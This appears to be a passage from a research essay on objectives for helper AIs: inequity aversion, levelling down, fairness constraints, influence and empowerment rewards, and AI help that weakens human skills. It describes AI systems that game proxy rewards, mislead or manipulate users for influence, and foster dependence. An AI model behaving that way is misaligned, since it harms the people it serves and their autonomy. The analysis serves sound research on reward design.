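The weight α applies when the player is behind and β when the player is ahead, so researchers often call them envy and guilt. With more than two players, each penalty is an average over the others. Players compare others only with themselves, so a gap between two other people doesn't affect a player's utility.

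Suppose an agent has 4, another has 10, and the first can pay 1 to destroy 6 of the other's payoff:

Do nothing: 4 − 6α

Pay 1 to destroy 6: 3 − α

Paying is better once α exceeds 0.2, even though the two lose 7 between them and neither gains. In general, an agent that will still have less than the other will pay 1 to destroy more than (1 + α)/α of the other's payoff. At α = 4, that is anything over 1.25. Fehr and Schmidt see no reason to put an upper limit on α, because some people in bargaining experiments behave as if their α were that high.

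Now suppose the agent has 10 and the other has 4. If the agent throws away 6, its utility goes from 10 − 6β to 4, which is an improvement only if β exceeds 1. Fehr and Schmidt find it very implausible that anyone would do this, so they keep β below 1. Sharing requires less guilt. If the agent hands over 3, both have 7, which is better for the agent than 10 − 6β once β exceeds 0.5. An agent with β between 0.5 and 1 will therefore share but not throw anything away. These limits describe people, but a designer could give a machine a β of 2.

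### Paying to destroy other people's money

People will pay to level down. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) ran an experiment with 116 people in groups of four. The players first earned money by betting. Two players in each group, chosen by alphabetical order of surname, had larger stakes to bet with and received an extra gift, and everyone knew this. On average, the favored players reached the final stage with about £11 and the others with about £6. Each player could then anonymously pay to destroy other players' money, at 2 to 25 pence per pound destroyed. Nobody could gain money by doing so.

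In the main sessions, 62.5% of players destroyed some of the others' money, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings to this destruction. Most players destroyed at least as much of the richest player's money as of anyone else's. This fits the idea of inequity aversion, but two findings do not fit the formula. Under the formula, the poorest player in a group of four gains from destroying money if α exceeds 0.06 at the lowest price and 3 at the highest. Far fewer people should destroy money at the highest price, yet Zizzo and Oswald found no correlation between the price and the decision to destroy. Players without the advantages also seemed to care whether others had won their money by betting or received it as a gift, but the formula includes only the amounts.

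Some players ended up with negative balances, which the experimenters raised to zero. A player who expected this could destroy others' money for free. However, bankruptcies were about as common among players who destroyed nothing. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo later carried out the decision of only one randomly chosen player per group, so nobody could both destroy others' money and have their own destroyed in the same round. Almost half the players still chose to destroy money, eliminating about 23% of the others' earnings.

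### Learning agents that fine each other

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built the formula into learning agents. In a game with many steps, one agent may eat an apple now and another may eat one ten steps later, which should not count as inequality. The agents therefore compare running totals in which old rewards fade:

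eᵢ(t) = γλ · eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here rᵢ(t) is agent i's reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how quickly past rewards fade.

Groups of five agents played two games in which each apple was worth 1. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from a river, and clearing it earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. In both games, an agent could give up 1 to fine another agent 50. Ordinary self-interested agents did badly in both games.

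The guilt weight solved Cleanup. An agent that has eaten more than the others can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for the others to eat. In groups where all five agents had the guilt weight, two of them regularly cleaned. The guilt weight helped only a little in Harvest. The envy weight didn't help in Cleanup, since a fine can discourage an agent from staying in the orchard but doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, the envy weight helped far more than the guilt weight, even when only one agent in five had it.

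An envious agent can gain by imposing fines. The best results came with an envy weight of α = 5, or 1.25 for each of the four other agents. Suppose an agent is 10 behind one greedy neighbor and level with the other three. Its envy penalty is 12.5. If it fines the neighbor, it loses 1 and falls 1 behind the other three, which adds a penalty of 3.75, but the 12.5 penalty disappears. The fine also takes five times what was needed to close the gap, but an agent without a guilt weight isn't penalized for the excess.

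Greedy agents learned from the fines to leave apples on the trees, so the group ended up with more reward even after subtracting the fines. But Hughes and colleagues call the method "grossly inefficient" because the group lost so much reward to fines. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the envy penalty.

In a smaller game, an agent can destroy its neighbor's apples without teaching the neighbor anything. Two agents sit in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent can press a button that removes all the apples the richer one hasn't yet eaten. Envious agents pressed it, although this gained them no apples and their neighbor had done nothing greedy. The same weight that protected the orchard in Harvest led to pure levelling down here, which a designer who tested it only in Harvest might not notice.

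### When abilities differ

In Harvest, all agents have the same abilities, so having more apples usually means having been greedier. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) studied a version with unequal abilities, in which five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. If every agent picks ten apples, half of them earn 5 and the other half earn 15, even though nobody has behaved badly.

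With the Fehr and Schmidt penalties, the low earners fell behind and stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues also tried a related reward that penalizes an agent when its reward differs from the average of the others'. The low earners then targeted the high earners with a beam that removes an agent from the game for 25 steps. Both objectives were meant to encourage cooperation, but they gave some agents a reason to stop cooperating.

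Demir and colleagues argue that equal payoffs are the wrong target in such games. They illustrate this with two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If he betrays his partner and the partner stays silent, he gets five years and the partner gets three. By years alone, the betrayer looks like the victim. Their remedy is to compare each agent with its own range:

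ê = (e − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far)

The betrayer then scores 1, his best possible result, and the silent partner scores 0. Agents that used this comparison, weighted for how strongly each could affect the others, cooperated more in all the unequal games. In Harvest, the low earners no longer singled out the high earners.

This comparison detects greed well, but it would be a poor way to decide who needs help. Suppose the woman relearning to walk has never reached more than two rooms and reaches two today, while her husband, who has reached anywhere from one to sixteen, reaches eight. She scores 1 and he scores 0.47, so the comparison treats him as the disadvantaged one. Equal payoffs would be no better as a target, because the quickest way for a helper to equalize how far they walk is to keep him in his chair.

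### The objection in philosophy

Parfit (1991), in *Equality or Priority?*, used levelling down as an argument against *telic egalitarianism*, the view that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it makes things better in one respect, however it comes about.
2. Levelling down removes inequality by making some people worse off and nobody better off.
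3. So, if inequality is bad in itself, levelling down makes things better in one respect.
4. But a change that is better for nobody is not better in any respect.
5. So inequality is not bad in itself.

On the telic view, a government that abolished public housing because there wasn't enough for everyone would have achieved something good. This argument doesn't affect people who object to inequality because of its effects, such as stigma or envy, or because someone caused it by acting unjustly.

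Larry Temkin rejects the fourth step in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, arguing that an outcome can be worse in some respect without being worse for anyone. Many people think something is wrong with a world where the wicked live better than saints, even if nobody would be better off under a fairer arrangement. Temkin also points to choices that affect who will be born. A policy may lead to future people with poor lives instead of different people with good ones. That outcome seems worse, even though the people with poor lives would otherwise never have existed. Anyone who accepts such cases can't dismiss the value of equality just because levelling down benefits nobody. The cases show only that the fourth step is not a safe premise, and equality's value would need a separate argument.

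Other egalitarians are pluralists, who value equality alongside people's welfare. They accept that levelling down is better in one respect, but say that the loss of welfare outweighs the gain in equality. Parfit (2012) answered that a moral theory has to be right about which facts make an outcome better. If levelling down isn't good in any respect, a theory that counts it as partly good is mistaken, even if its overall verdicts are correct.

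That dispute matters less for a machine, because a helper acts only on the total score. A pluralist objective might be

score = total payoff − λ · (sum of the gaps between people)

For two people with 10 and 4, taking 6 from the richer one lowers both the total and the gap by 6, so levelling down raises the score only if λ exceeds 1. In a group of twelve, a λ of 0.1 is enough, because lowering the best-off person by 1 reduces the total by 1 but shrinks eleven gaps by 1 each, which reduces the inequality penalty by 1.1. Fehr and Schmidt avoid this dependence on group size by averaging the gaps instead of adding them up.

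Parfit's alternative is the *priority view*, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Parfit (1997) introduces it with a case from Thomas Nagel. A family with one disabled child and one healthy child can move to a city, where the disabled child would get treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the disabled child even if the healthy one would benefit more. Suppose the disabled child's level of well-being is 1 and the healthy child's is 9, and that the city would add 3 to the first and the suburb 5 to the second. If the score is the sum of the square roots of their levels, the city adds 1 to it and the suburb adds 0.74. The disabled child's benefit counts for more because that child is so badly off, and it would count just as much for an only child. Each person's contribution to the score depends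 only on their own level, so making someone worse off can never improve it.

### Fairness constraints in machine learning

Levelling down also occurs in software that makes decisions about people. Developers often require a program to perform equally well for different groups. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) explain how this requirement can go wrong, using the example of a program that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones.

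Suppose an AI that predicts cancer risk catches 70% of future cancers among Black patients and 90% among white patients. Its developers first make it classify more borderline Black patients as high-risk, which raises the 70% to 80%. Going further would cause too many false alarms. They can close the remaining gap by making the AI classify borderline white patients as low-risk until it catches only 80% of their cancers too. It then misses 100 more of every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, and no Black patient benefits. If the hospital could scan only a fixed number of people, the white patients' places might go to Black patients, but that would be redistribution rather than levelling down.

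The second step can happen without anyone intending it. Requiring equal rates doesn't specify what the rate should be, so standard methods pick the one that reduces overall accuracy the least. Changing the least certain predictions loses the least accuracy, and both groups have some of these. Changing them in opposite directions in the two groups closes the gap with less loss of accuracy than bringing the worse-off group all the way up.

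Mittelstadt and colleagues tested two popular fairness toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on examples from the toolkits' own guides. The reported figures rose for the worse-off group and fell for the better-off group. These are not pure cases of levelling down, since one group gained, and the results don't show whether the other group's loss was necessary. Developers usually report only the size of the gap, which hides the loss. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite an analysis of image-recognition systems in which most fairness methods lowered the detection rate for every group.

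They call this another example of Goodhart's law and propose setting a minimum rate that the program must reach for every group. Making the program worse for white patients does not help meet a minimum for Black patients, so the constraint no longer rewards it.

### Adding up power without levelling down

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* combines people's power in a way that favors the weak without comparing people directly. If I is one person's power in bits, measured by the goals she can attain, the power of a group is

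P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over everyone in the group, and ξ, which is above 0, sets how strongly the objective protects people with little power. Each person's term shrinks as her power grows, so a person with little power dominates the sum. The objective rewards redistribution but not levelling down. For example, with ξ = 1 and two people who have 3 bits and 1 bit of power, P is 0.68. Moving one bit from the stronger person to the weaker raises P to 1, while cutting the stronger person to 1 bit lowers it to 0.

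The protection of the weak can be extreme. The paper proves that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain for k people who start with 1 bit each can make up for another person's loss of her only bit. For ξ = 3, the limit is 7. Suppose eight people each have a choice between two things. If one of them loses that choice, P falls even if the other seven become all-powerful. If there are eight others, raising each of them to slightly more than 2 bits, a choice among a little over four things, is enough to make up for the loss. It is hard to defend a principle by which adding one person makes a modest gain for each of the others enough, when no gain was enough before. The paper acknowledges that this aversion to inequality may look extreme and defends it by appeal to minimal individual rights.

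Powerful people can lose a lot under this objective. With ξ = 3, suppose one person has 10 bits, or 1,024 attainable goals, and another has 1 bit. The helper would cut the first person to 4 bits, or 16 goals, if this gave the second person another hundredth of a bit. Heitzig and Potham list this kind of redistribution of power as a possible side effect.

Even pure levelling down barely lowers this objective. If the helper cuts the first person's power from 10 bits to 4 and nobody gains, P falls by only 0.003 bits. Heitzig and Potham's helper chooses better actions more often, but doesn't always choose the best one. In a one-step choice where a one-bit advantage makes an action about 1,000 times as likely, it would make this cut 49.5% of the time. A small error in its estimate of the weaker person's power could also make the cut score higher than no cut.

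### What rules out levelling down

The table compares several objectives for two people who start with 10 and 4. For the last one, the payoffs are bits of power.

| Objective | 10 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 7 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total minus 1.5 times the gap | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| Total minus 0.5 times the gap | 11 | 8 | 14 |
| The lower of the two payoffs | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Sum of square roots | 5.16 | 4 | 5.29 |
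| Heitzig and Potham's P, with ξ = 1 | 3.98 | 3 | 6 |

Only the first of the five objectives levels down, preferring 4 and 4 to 10 and 4. Its score, unlike theirs, can fall when somebody gains and nobody loses. A dislike of inequality does not cause levelling down, because all five objectives favor an equal split of the same total.

An objective rules out levelling down if its score is *strictly increasing* in every person's payoff, meaning that the score rises whenever one person gains and nobody else's payoff changes. Levelling down lowers at least one payoff and raises none, so it always lowers such a score. An objective that counts only the lower payoff lacks this property. It never rewards levelling down, but it doesn't discourage it either, so a helper might destroy the richer person's surplus to save itself a little effort.

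When α is above zero, Fehr and Schmidt's utility falls if someone who is already ahead gains more. Keeping β below 1 ensures that agents value their own payoffs, but it does not prevent this. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) instead gave agents a weighted average of everyone's rewards, with extra weight on low ones. When rewards are positive, this average rises whenever anyone with a positive weight gains. In Cleanup and Harvest, these agents earned more in total than inequity-averse agents, and their earnings were more equal.

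A strictly increasing objective can still favor a fine in Harvest if the fine saves enough apples for later, because then somebody gains, but it would never favor pressing the button that empties the other agent's room.

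## Rewards for influencing others and for raising others' reward

Inequity-averse agents need to see what the others earn. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) used the same two apple games, Cleanup and Harvest, to test a reward that depends only on what the others do. This *influence reward* is a bonus for having a causal effect on another agent's actions. Jaques and colleagues proposed it to help agents coordinate and communicate, not as a measure of care. It is still worth examining as a proxy for care, because affecting someone is easy to confuse with helping them.

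### Comparing what happened with what would have happened

Call the influencer k and the other agent j. The bonus compares how j acts, given what k did, with how j would have acted on average if k had done other things:

c = Σ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) · log₂ [p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) / p(aⱼ | s)]

The sum runs over j's possible actions. The probability p(aⱼ | s) averages j's behavior over all of k's possible actions, weighted by how often k takes each one in that situation. If there are several other agents, k adds up its influence on each. k's full reward is αe + βc, where e is the reward from the game and α and β are weights.

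Suppose two routes lead from the woman's bedroom to the kitchen. The robot points left or right equally often, and she follows it 90% of the time, so on average she goes left half the time. When the robot points left, it earns

0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits

The robot would receive a bonus of 1 bit if she always followed it and nothing if she ignored it. Averaged over the robot's actions, the bonus is the information that its actions carry about hers. Jaques and colleagues therefore describe the bonus as a social form of empowerment, in which one agent has power over another's actions.

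A robot that always does the same thing in a given situation earns no bonus, because what it does never differs from what it does on average. It would earn nothing for steadying a woman's arm on every trip, even if she could not walk without that help.

### What the influencers learned

Jaques and colleagues ran three experiments with groups of five agents. In the first, agents influenced others through their movements. In the second, they could also send symbols, and the bonus trained only their choice of symbols. In the third, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and used those predictions to compute its own bonus. The table gives the group's total reward at the end of training.

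| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through movements | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through symbols | 166 | 951 |
| Influence computed from own predictions | 392 | 588 |

All three versions did better than agents without a bonus, but none beat inequity aversion in both games.

In one successful Cleanup group, the influencer moved only when it was going for an apple. The other agents could see only part of the map, but they could infer from the influencer's movement whether an apple had grown out of their sight. The influencer earned its bonus when a neighbor changed course in response.

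In a simpler test, one agent was trapped in a box and another could either open the box or eat apples. The free agent never opened the box without the bonus, but did so in 88% of trials with it. This shows that the bonus produces influence, but the only special action available was helpful.

### Why misleading someone can pay as well as informing her

Suppose one of the two routes to the kitchen has a wet floor. One robot always points to the dry route and another always points to the wet one. If the woman follows either robot 90% of the time, both earn 0.53 bits, even though she takes the dry route on 90% of her trips with the first robot and only 10% with the second. The formula includes only the probabilities of her actions, not what happens to her afterwards. Jaques and colleagues consider it an advantage that agents can compute the bonus without seeing one another's rewards, but this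 also prevents the bonus from depending on whether the other agent benefits.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence others through its movements in uncooperative ways. They argue that messages don't have this problem because a listener can ignore them. The listener learns only from its own reward in the game, so it should respond only to messages that help it. Their results fit this argument. Influence rose above its average in fewer than 10% of steps, which suggests that listeners were selective. Across 100 training conditions, agents that were influenced more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest, but better training settings could have raised both. They add that a liar loses influence over time only if the agents meet repeatedly.

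Even with an ideal listener, the argument guarantees little. If the woman would otherwise have to guess which floor is dry, she does best to follow any advice that is right more than half the time. A robot that is right 60% of the time then earns the full 1 bit, the same as a robot that is always right. If she could choose correctly 95% of the time by looking for herself, she would ignore the 60% robot. The less she can find out on her own, the less accurate the robot's advice has to be for her to follow it.

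A listener who is still learning can also follow bad advice for a long time. Suppose she estimates the robot's honesty as (true messages + 1) / (all messages + 2). After 20 true messages, her estimate is 95%. The robot could then mislead her 20 times in a row before her estimate fell to 50%. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) reviews methods that let agents change one another's rewards, and warns that a learner may be deceived into acting against its own interest. If the dry route is worth 1 to the woman and the robot's praise is worth 2, she will learn to take the wet route whenever that earns her praise. The defense assumed that the speaker could not change the listener's reward.

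Credulous listeners are the hardest case for the defense, and there is evidence from real people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models argue about politics with 76,977 British adults. In one condition, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's belief most. With open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Participants could ignore what they read, but they had only about nine minutes and little chance to check it.

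The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims, by about 0.3 points for each additional one. Selecting for influence apparently favored replies with more claims, whether or not the claims were true.

### Is it a reward for manipulation?

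In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation differ: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* for a behavior if the behavior raises its reward in training. An influence reward, by design, creates an incentive for any behavior that changes what people do.

A system has *intent* if it can be understood as planning how its behavior will affect some objective, rather than finding that behavior by chance. Jaques and colleagues' third experiment does not clearly show intent, although each agent predicts how others would have responded to different actions. The agent uses these predictions to score an action it has already taken, and a trained agent may just repeat what scored well. Better evidence of intent would be an influencer that finds new signals when its neighbors stop responding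 to the old ones.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion when a person knows about the influence and agrees to it, and coercion when she knows but doesn't agree. The robot gets the same bonus whether it advises the woman openly, tricks her or threatens her, as long as her behavior changes by the same amount.

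The formula also omits *harm*. Requiring the robot to be truthful would not make up for this omission, since true statements can manipulate too. Carroll and colleagues give the example of telling someone about recent plane crashes to keep them from flying.

An influence reward therefore meets the first axis, may meet the second, and leaves the other two to circumstances.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation by its process, as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. On this view, manipulation wrongs the person even if it fails. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

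Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, when its instructions called for them. The share was 8.8% when the model had only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. Both versions influenced people more than static information cards did, with no significant difference between them. But in conversations about investments, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening people's existing leanings. A reward for influence would thus have favored manipulation little in the policy conversations and more in the investment ones.

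### Adding other people's rewards to one's own

A designer who wants the helper to benefit people could reward it for what those people gain instead of what they do. The simplest version adds the others' rewards to the helper's own. Jaques and colleagues tried this for comparison, and total reward rose in both games. But in every Cleanup solution with a total reward above 20, at least one agent received zero or negative reward.

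*Social value orientation*, a concept from psychology, is a person's preferred split between their own reward and other people's. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express it as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

Each agent receives its own reward minus a penalty for missing a target angle, which is 0° for a selfish agent, 45° for an agent that wants equal rewards, and 90° for a pure altruist. In a version of Harvest, groups of altruists earned 1,553 in total, against 588 for selfish groups. But on an equality scale where 1 means everyone earns the same, the altruists scored 0.29 and the selfish agents 0.90. Most of the altruists served the others, while a few collected the apples. In Cleanup, mixed populations with an average target of 75° did better than pure altruists on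 both total reward (1,939 against 564) and equality (0.87 against 0.41).

The angle also ignores the size of the rewards. If an agent that aims for 45° has 4 and the others average 10, the angle is 68°. The agent could reach its target by cutting the others to 4, which is levelling down. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, use a weighted sum instead:

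U = own reward · cos θ + average reward of the others · sin θ

At 45°, cutting the others' reward from 10 to 4 lowers this score from 9.9 to 5.7. The sum still gives no preference to whoever has less. Wei and colleagues add that preference, and their experiments suggest that altruism gets agents to contribute to the common good, while fairness makes the contributions mutual.

These repairs concern how to combine rewards, and they take the rewards themselves for granted. In the games, an apple is worth 1 because the rules define it that way. A person's reward has to come from some record, such as a rating or a count of trips, and the helper can raise the record without the good it stands for. Suppose the woman rates each day from 1 to 10, and the helper's score is w times her rating minus its own effort:

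| The day | Effort | Her rating | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking practice | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Treats and entertainment | 3 | 8 | 5 |

The helper chooses practice if w is below 2/3 and chooses treats if w is above 2/3. Giving her more weight makes the outcome worse for her, because the weight applies to the rating.

Even a score that people receive in cash can leave out part of what they want. McKee, Bai and Fiske had people play a coin-collecting game with four artificial agents, in which taking a coin of the other player's color reduced that player's score. In the first study, players earned 10 cents per point. When an agent seemed one standard deviation warmer, the odds of a player preferring it were 3.0 times as high, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the player's own score multiplied the odds by 2.1. In a later study, people chose whether to play with the agent again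 or play alone, and perceived warmth and competence predicted their choice better than the score did. Rewarding agents for seeming warm would not solve the problem, because an agent could learn to seem warm without being useful.

### Rewarding another's control instead of control over them

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the influence reward with *altruistic empowerment*, in which one agent maximizes another's empowerment. If the woman has one open door, unlocking a second raises her empowerment from 0 to 1 bit. Pointing at a door does not raise it, even if she always obeys. Franzmeyer and colleagues' helpers had a similar aim, but Shah and colleagues compute empowerment for agents that continuously act on one another.

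They treat an agent's actions as a signal to its own future state, and everyone else's actions as interference. In the simplest case, with a signal of strength S and noise of strength N, its empowerment is

𝓔 = ½ log₂(1 + S/N)

With S = 15 and N = 1, the agent has 2 bits. If a neighbor's movements add 4 to the noise, the agent has only 1 bit. An altruistic neighbor therefore seeks situations where its own movements interfere less or the agent's actions have more effect.

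Shah and colleagues tested this on two simulated pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, each with a motor at its hinge. When each pendulum maximized its own empowerment and one was much stronger, the strong one tended to swing upright and hold the weak one down. When the right pendulum maximized the left one's empowerment instead, the left one could stand upright even when its motor was too weak to do so otherwise. Making the right pendulum stronger let the left one stand with an even weaker motor.

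Altruistic empowerment still measures control rather than benefit, and someone has to choose whose control counts. Shah and colleagues simulated a flock of 100 agents in which 99 maximized the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader moved in the opposite direction to the rest. The others lined up with one another and gave up their own freedom to choose a direction, a loss their objective did not count.

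## Helpers that raise success and lower competence

Ratings can mislead a helper, and empowerment is hard to compute. A designer can avoid both by rewarding the helper whenever a task succeeds, as with the robot that carries a woman to her kitchen:

r = 1 if the task succeeds, and 0 otherwise

The formula doesn't account for who did the task. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the result, but people often learn a task, or stay able to do it, only by doing it themselves.

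### Practice and decay

Suppose the woman can complete half of her trips alone when the robot arrives. Call this share k, her skill. A week of walking closes a tenth of the gap between k and 1, and a week in the robot's arms costs her a tenth of k:

Walking: k → k + 0.1 · (1 − k)

Carried: k → 0.9 · k

The robot completes 90% of trips when it carries her, because it sometimes gets stuck in a doorway.

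| Weeks | Success the robot records if it always carries her | Her success alone, if it has carried her | Her success alone, if she has walked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 17% | 83% |
| 20 | 90% | 6% | 94% |
| 50 | 90% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

The robot's record stays at 90% while her own ability disappears.

If each week's reward is the share of trips completed, 20 weeks of carrying earn 18 and 20 weeks of walking earn 15.6. Over 100 weeks, carrying earns 90 and walking earns 95. The two are level at about 50 weeks, so a robot with a shorter horizon carries her. In general, as long as the horizon is long enough for her skill to level off, walking earns more when

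n > (1 − k₀) / (a · (1 − c))

where n is the number of weeks, k₀ is her starting skill, a is the rate at which she learns, and c is the robot's success rate when it carries her. If engineers improve that rate from 90% to 99%, the break-even point moves from 50 weeks to 500, or almost ten years. So the better a helper is at the task, the further ahead it has to look before it lets the person practice.

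In real practice, walking can lead to falls, some skills last for years without use, and a therapist would mix walking with rest. But the problem remains as long as ability grows with use and the score doesn't measure ability.

### Delegation or dependence

People often give up skills without harm. Someone who has forgotten long division since buying a calculator may never miss it. Distinguishing harmless delegation from dependence requires knowing how the person performs when the help stops and whether they wanted the skill.

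Performance nearly always drops when useful help stops, so a drop alone doesn't show that the help did harm. To measure harm, we should compare the woman's success after the help ends with what it would have been if she had never had it. After 20 weeks of carrying, her success falls from 90% to 6% on the day the robot leaves. She would have reached 94% by walking, so the carrying lowered her success by 88 percentage points. If her injury had made walking impossible from the start, losing the robot would be just as painful, but the carrying would have done her no harm. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) similarly distinguishes what people produce with a tool from the change in what they can do without it, including after a delay and on new problems.

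It is harder to tell whether she wanted the skill. She may need it for something else she wants. Shen and Tamkin (2026) point out in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* that programmers who let AI write their code still have to find its mistakes, which takes understanding they may not have gained. Her behavior is also a poor guide, because a woman who has stopped setting out for the kitchen may have lost either the interest or the strength. Giles and Chan found that an observer who wrongly assumed the walker was already practiced misread the earliest walks most badly, and a helper would have to decide during those early walks whether to let her practice.

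### Pupils and programmers

In most studies of chatbots and learning, the researchers chose what the chatbot would do. These studies can test whether people learn less when a helper does the work for them, but not whether a helper rewarded for success would learn to do the work for them.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school practiced math in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One group had only textbooks and notes, another had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and the third had a version that gave hints instead of solutions. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils with textbooks, but 17% worse on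 a later exam without AI. Pupils with the hint-giving version did 127% better in practice, with no detectable harm to their exam scores. A designer who saw only the practice scores would have preferred either chatbot to the textbook.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in sessions of about 15 minutes. The researchers gave 354 American adults 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning. On the last three problems, that group solved 57% and the control group solved 74%. The group that lost the chatbot also skipped more problems (20% compared with 11%), although wrong answers carried no penalty.

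Part of that gap probably arose because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Together with an attention check, this removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only six of the 191 with it, since weak solvers could pass the threshold with the chatbot's help. In a second experiment, with 667 people, they used a pretest instead. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

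In that second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers later solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The hints may not explain this difference, because people who chose different ways of working probably differed in ability or effort from the start, despite similar pretest scores. Those who had the chatbot but said they never used it solved 89%, far more than the control group, even though both groups had worked alone. Probably few participants signed up to get better at fractions, so for many of them, asking for answers may have been harmless delegation.

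*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same self-selection problem. People who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked.

The skill matters more for programmers. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 of them up to 35 minutes to do two tasks with Trio, a Python library they did not know. Half had a chatbot that would write the full solution on request. The chatbot group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. They scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors.

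Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) also uses screen recordings to compare four participants who left all the coding to the chatbot with seven who asked it only about concepts. The first group took 19.5 minutes and averaged 39% on the quiz, while the second took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. A helper rewarded for fast completion would favor doing all the coding, even though this saved only two and a half minutes. These groups are tiny, though, and participants chose how to use the chatbot.

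Help can also teach. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students who had AI during a learning session scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a test taken without it. For comparison, students who had no AI gained 1.02 standard deviations from the session. A smaller benefit from the AI remained a week later. Some of it may come from cheating, since the estimate fell to 0.15 when the researchers excluded students who admitted breaking the test rules. According to Fan, the gains were concentrated among students who asked for explanations, while those who had the AI generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

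The losses can also last. Fan cites a trial in which students with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI finished one task in 5.9 minutes, compared with 11.4 minutes for students without it. Right after the session, 24% of the students with AI could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, and 41% could not at a later test. Among students without AI, the figure was 4% both times.

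The largest datasets are observational. Fan describes a learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions. After ChatGPT became available, students there spent less time on problems it could solve. Their scores rose in unsupervised work but fell in supervised tests of what they remembered, as expected of a Goodhart failure. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Practice that looked AI-assisted was associated with slower skill growth, except among users on the rosters of elite contests. A likely reason is that those contests test people without AI, which filters out those who let it replace their practice.

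Flattery may also increase reliance. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering chatbots made people less willing to make amends, and that participants trusted those chatbots more and were more willing to use them again. That is reliance, but the researchers didn't test whether people became worse at handling conflicts on their own, which would show dependence.

### Doctors after the software is gone

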